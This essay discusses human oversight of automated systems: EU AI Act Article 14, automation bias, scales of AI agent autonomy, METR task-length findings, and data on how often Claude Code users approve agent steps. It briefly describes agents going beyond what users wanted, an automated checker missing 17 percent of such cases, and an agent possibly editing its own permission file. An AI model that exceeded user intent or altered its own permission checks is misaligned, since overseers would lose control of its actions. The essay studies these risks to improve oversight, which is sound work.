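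When a bank officer receives a recommendation on every loan and clicks "accept" or "reject", the officer's input determines each decision, but that isn't enough under Article 14. An officer who doesn't know that the system performs badly for self-employed applicants lacks the necessary understanding. If the bank's software sends the rejection letter before the officer can change the result, the officer's formal power to reverse it has no practical effect.

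Article 14 also requires that the overseer be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Being aware of this tendency is easier than resisting it, so a bank could test for resistance by slipping 20 recommendations known to be wrong into an officer's ordinary work. An officer who catches only 4 of them adds little protection, even if they did well in the training course on bias.

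The provision mentions only the mistake of relying too much on a system, but people can also rely on it too little. The students who sorted rectangles with a very accurate machine did so, and their interventions made the results worse. A bank that trained its officers only to distrust the software might get the same outcome. The bank should therefore mix the planted errors with correct recommendations, so that it can also count how often officers overturn correct ones.

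For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer independently misses half of the false matches, together they miss a quarter, but if both accept whatever match the machine reports, the second reviewer doesn't catch any more errors than the first.

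Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone it to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay did not change the list of abilities.

### If each rule used a single measure

All three texts combine several conditions. If lawmakers replaced those conditions with the operator's inputs, the operator's feelings or the sophistication of the algorithm, each text would give the wrong result in some cases.

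| Rule | Using only inputs | Using only felt control | Using only sophistication |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Would treat a driver who must watch the road like a passenger who may read, since neither touches the controls | Would let a confident driver look away from a car that still needs watching | Would miss a simple airport shuttle that nobody is driving |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Would treat a weapon that a supervisor can stop like one that nobody can | Would approve a weapon whose operator feels in charge but has 3 seconds to decide | Would rate the Altius as less controlled than the older Harpy, though a person approves its attacks |
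| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Would count a click on every loan as oversight | Would miss automation bias, because officers who trust the system may feel quite comfortable | Would pass a one-line scoring formula whose decisions nobody can reverse |

An operator's inputs are easier to inspect than the operator's feelings of control or the algorithm's sophistication, and a required approval at least gives a person a chance to refuse. Feelings are the least useful for classifying machines, although an operator who feels out of control may have noticed a real fault. Sophistication is most useful for deciding how much testing a system needs.

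### Two scales for AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as editing files or running commands. No law yet sorts agents into levels the way SAE International sorts cars, but researchers have proposed scales, some based on the operator's role and others on the sophistication of the algorithm.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, start from the user and define five levels by the user's role.

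| Level | User's role | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent share the planning and the work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or an action needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can watch it or shut it off |

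Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A company can make a very capable model stop for approval, or let a poor one run unsupervised. They also propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the level of autonomy at which an agent may operate.

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) inspect an agent's orchestration code, the code around the language model that gives it tools and passes it the results of its actions. They score this code on impact, meaning what the agent can do and where, and on oversight, meaning how far people can follow its work and step in. The method does not require running the agent, so it is cheaper than a live test and avoids the risk of damage during one. They demonstrated it on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents.

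Suppose a user tells a coding agent, "Make the login page work on phones." The agent reads the project and proposes 40 steps, waiting for a yes or no after each one. The next day the user gives the same agent a similar job but switches on automatic approval.

| | User approves each step | Approval is automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | One sentence | One sentence |
| Role on the scale of Feng and colleagues | Approver | Observer |
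| Impact in the code | Can edit files and run commands | The same |
| Oversight in the code | Program waits for a person | Program doesn't wait |
| Language model | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The change affects the rating on both scales, although it may consist of a single setting, and in neither case is a more sophisticated algorithm the reason. The code-based scale is therefore not the kind of algorithm-based definition that equates sophistication with a loss of control. An engineer could replace the language model with a far more capable one without changing the orchestration code, and the score would stay the same.

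The scales differ more when the user adds a sandbox, an isolated copy of the project where the agent can't damage anything else. The user is still an observer, so the role-based level remains 5. Under the code-based method, oversight is still weak but the sandbox lowers the impact, which a regulator worried about damage would want to know.

The approver role also doesn't fit the first day's work perfectly. At level 4 the agent is supposed to interrupt the user only when necessary, but this agent interrupts them 40 times. A user who rejects several steps and rewrites the plan is working more like a collaborator, while one who presses "yes" 40 times without reading is an observer. The code is the same in all these cases, so somebody has to look at what users do to tell them apart.

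Feng and colleagues' separation of autonomy from capability also becomes harder to maintain when someone tries to measure an agent's level. They suggest finding the least user involvement an agent needs to reach a set standard of performance. An improvement in the model alone could then raise the agent's level, even if the company still required it to ask for approval. A certificate would have to state whether the level describes the help an agent needs or the permission it has.

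### Twenty-seven hours of work from one sentence

The user's sentence about the login page leaves most choices to the agent, and agents can now handle much longer jobs. On 20 November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. METR used new, harder tasks for the latest figure, so the two numbers don't give an exact rate of growth.

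These hours measure how long a person would need to do the task, not how long the model runs, so they indicate how much work can follow from one input. If a skilled engineer makes one significant choice every 15 minutes, a 27-hour task contains 108 choices. An instruction of a few sentences might settle five or ten of them.

The LHCA, a scale designed for vehicles, would probably put a one-hour task and a 27-hour task at level 4, because in both cases the operator sets a goal for the machine. Andrews criticised the scale for putting two quite different orders to a drone on the same level, and the differences within a level are much larger with AI agents. These differences also grow without any change to the interface, since METR found that the task length it measured for AI agents was doubling about every 3.6 months. A user who types the same kind of instruction as a year ago may be delegating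 many times as much work.

METR's figure measures capability, not how much control people have given up. A model with a 27-hour time horizon can still stop for approval after every edit. The figure also means that the model fails half of the tasks of that length. METR can count these failures because its tasks have checkable answers. A user who wants a well-organised program or a fair summary of a dispute may have no such check, and would have to review the model's choices one by one to find out whether it had succeeded.

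### How often people say no

In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of the agent's requests for permission. At that rate, the user with the login page would refuse about 3 of the 40 steps.

A high approval rate is ambiguous. Users who approved 93 percent of the steps would be refusing too many if 99 percent were harmless, but letting through many they should have stopped if only 80 percent were. Interpreting the rate requires a second number, such as the share of bad steps that users refuse, which the planted errors in the bank example would provide.

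*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, an Anthropic study from February 2026, found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between two user messages), compared with 5 percent for newer users.

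Judging by their interruptions, many of the experienced users seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for trouble, as a driving instructor does with a good learner. Someone who counted only approvals might think they had given up control. Watching for trouble may be better oversight, because a person who expects to press "yes" 40 times can easily stop reading. But the interruptions may have other explanations. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which go wrong more often, and people who found the agent unmanageable may have stopped using it before they became experienced. An interruption also doesn't show that the user caught the mistake in time.

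On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. These pauses help the user, but they give the agent some control over when a person gets to decide, and an agent won't ask about a risky step if it doesn't recognise the risk.

Software can also approve an agent's actions. In the auto mode that Anthropic introduced in 2026, a second model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. When the company tested it on a small set of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the checker missed 17 percent. That is much better than approving everything, and might be better than a tired person. The user has still moved towards observing on the scale of Feng and colleagues. An inspector who found "approval required" in the code would need to check whether a person or a program gives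 the approval.

### What to record besides the input

A designer or regulator needs to record whether an operator "sets a goal" or "approves each step", who else can change what the machine does, how long a person has to intervene, and whether intervening works. Recording only the operator's role will miss most of the problems in these examples.

The first item is a list of hidden authority. For an aircraft, it would have included MCAS and the conditions under which it moved the stabilizer. For a coding agent, it should include who can switch on automatic approval, which programs approve or block actions, and whether the agent can edit the file that sets which commands need permission. The list should also include the supplier, because an update can suddenly change a machine's behaviour. For military AI systems, the White House memorandum requires, through contracts or other means, that no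 company be able to disable or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

Operators should then describe what they think can override them, without looking at the list. Any difference between their answers and the list is a fault in the training or the display that can be corrected before it causes an accident. This uses operators' perceptions better than asking them how much in control they feel.

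Time to intervene runs from the first sign of trouble that the operator could notice to the moment when the harm can't be undone. If a car gives 10 seconds' warning on average but less than 4 seconds in one case out of ten, and drivers need 5 seconds to respond, at least a tenth of the handovers will come too late. The record should therefore include the shortest times as well as the average, and how long real operators took to respond, including tired ones who had been watching for hours.

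The user of a coding agent may have almost no time to intervene. A command to delete a folder can finish before anybody reads it, and in that case a stop button doesn't help. The user can only refuse the deletion beforehand, if the agent needs approval, or undo it afterwards by restoring a backup. Keeping backups for a week gives the user that long to recover the folder, without making the agent less capable or requiring more detailed instructions.

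Engineers can test whether intervention works. They could press "stop" at random moments during 100 tasks and record how many commands still ran, whether any background programs carried on and what state the files were in. Even 100 successes would leave some doubt, because a stop button that fails 3 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing such a test. The tests should also include the faults that would make somebody press the button, such as a lost connection or a sensor that gives false readings, since a control that works under normal conditions may fail when other parts of the system do.

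The Senate committee's draft would require some of these records. According to the Arms Control Association, the military would have to keep the data and logic behind each target selection and set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also make the Pentagon's office of operational testing responsible for checking that the systems work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. Near misses are particularly useful because they include cases where an operator saw a fault and stopped the machine in time, which a repository of accidents alone would omit.
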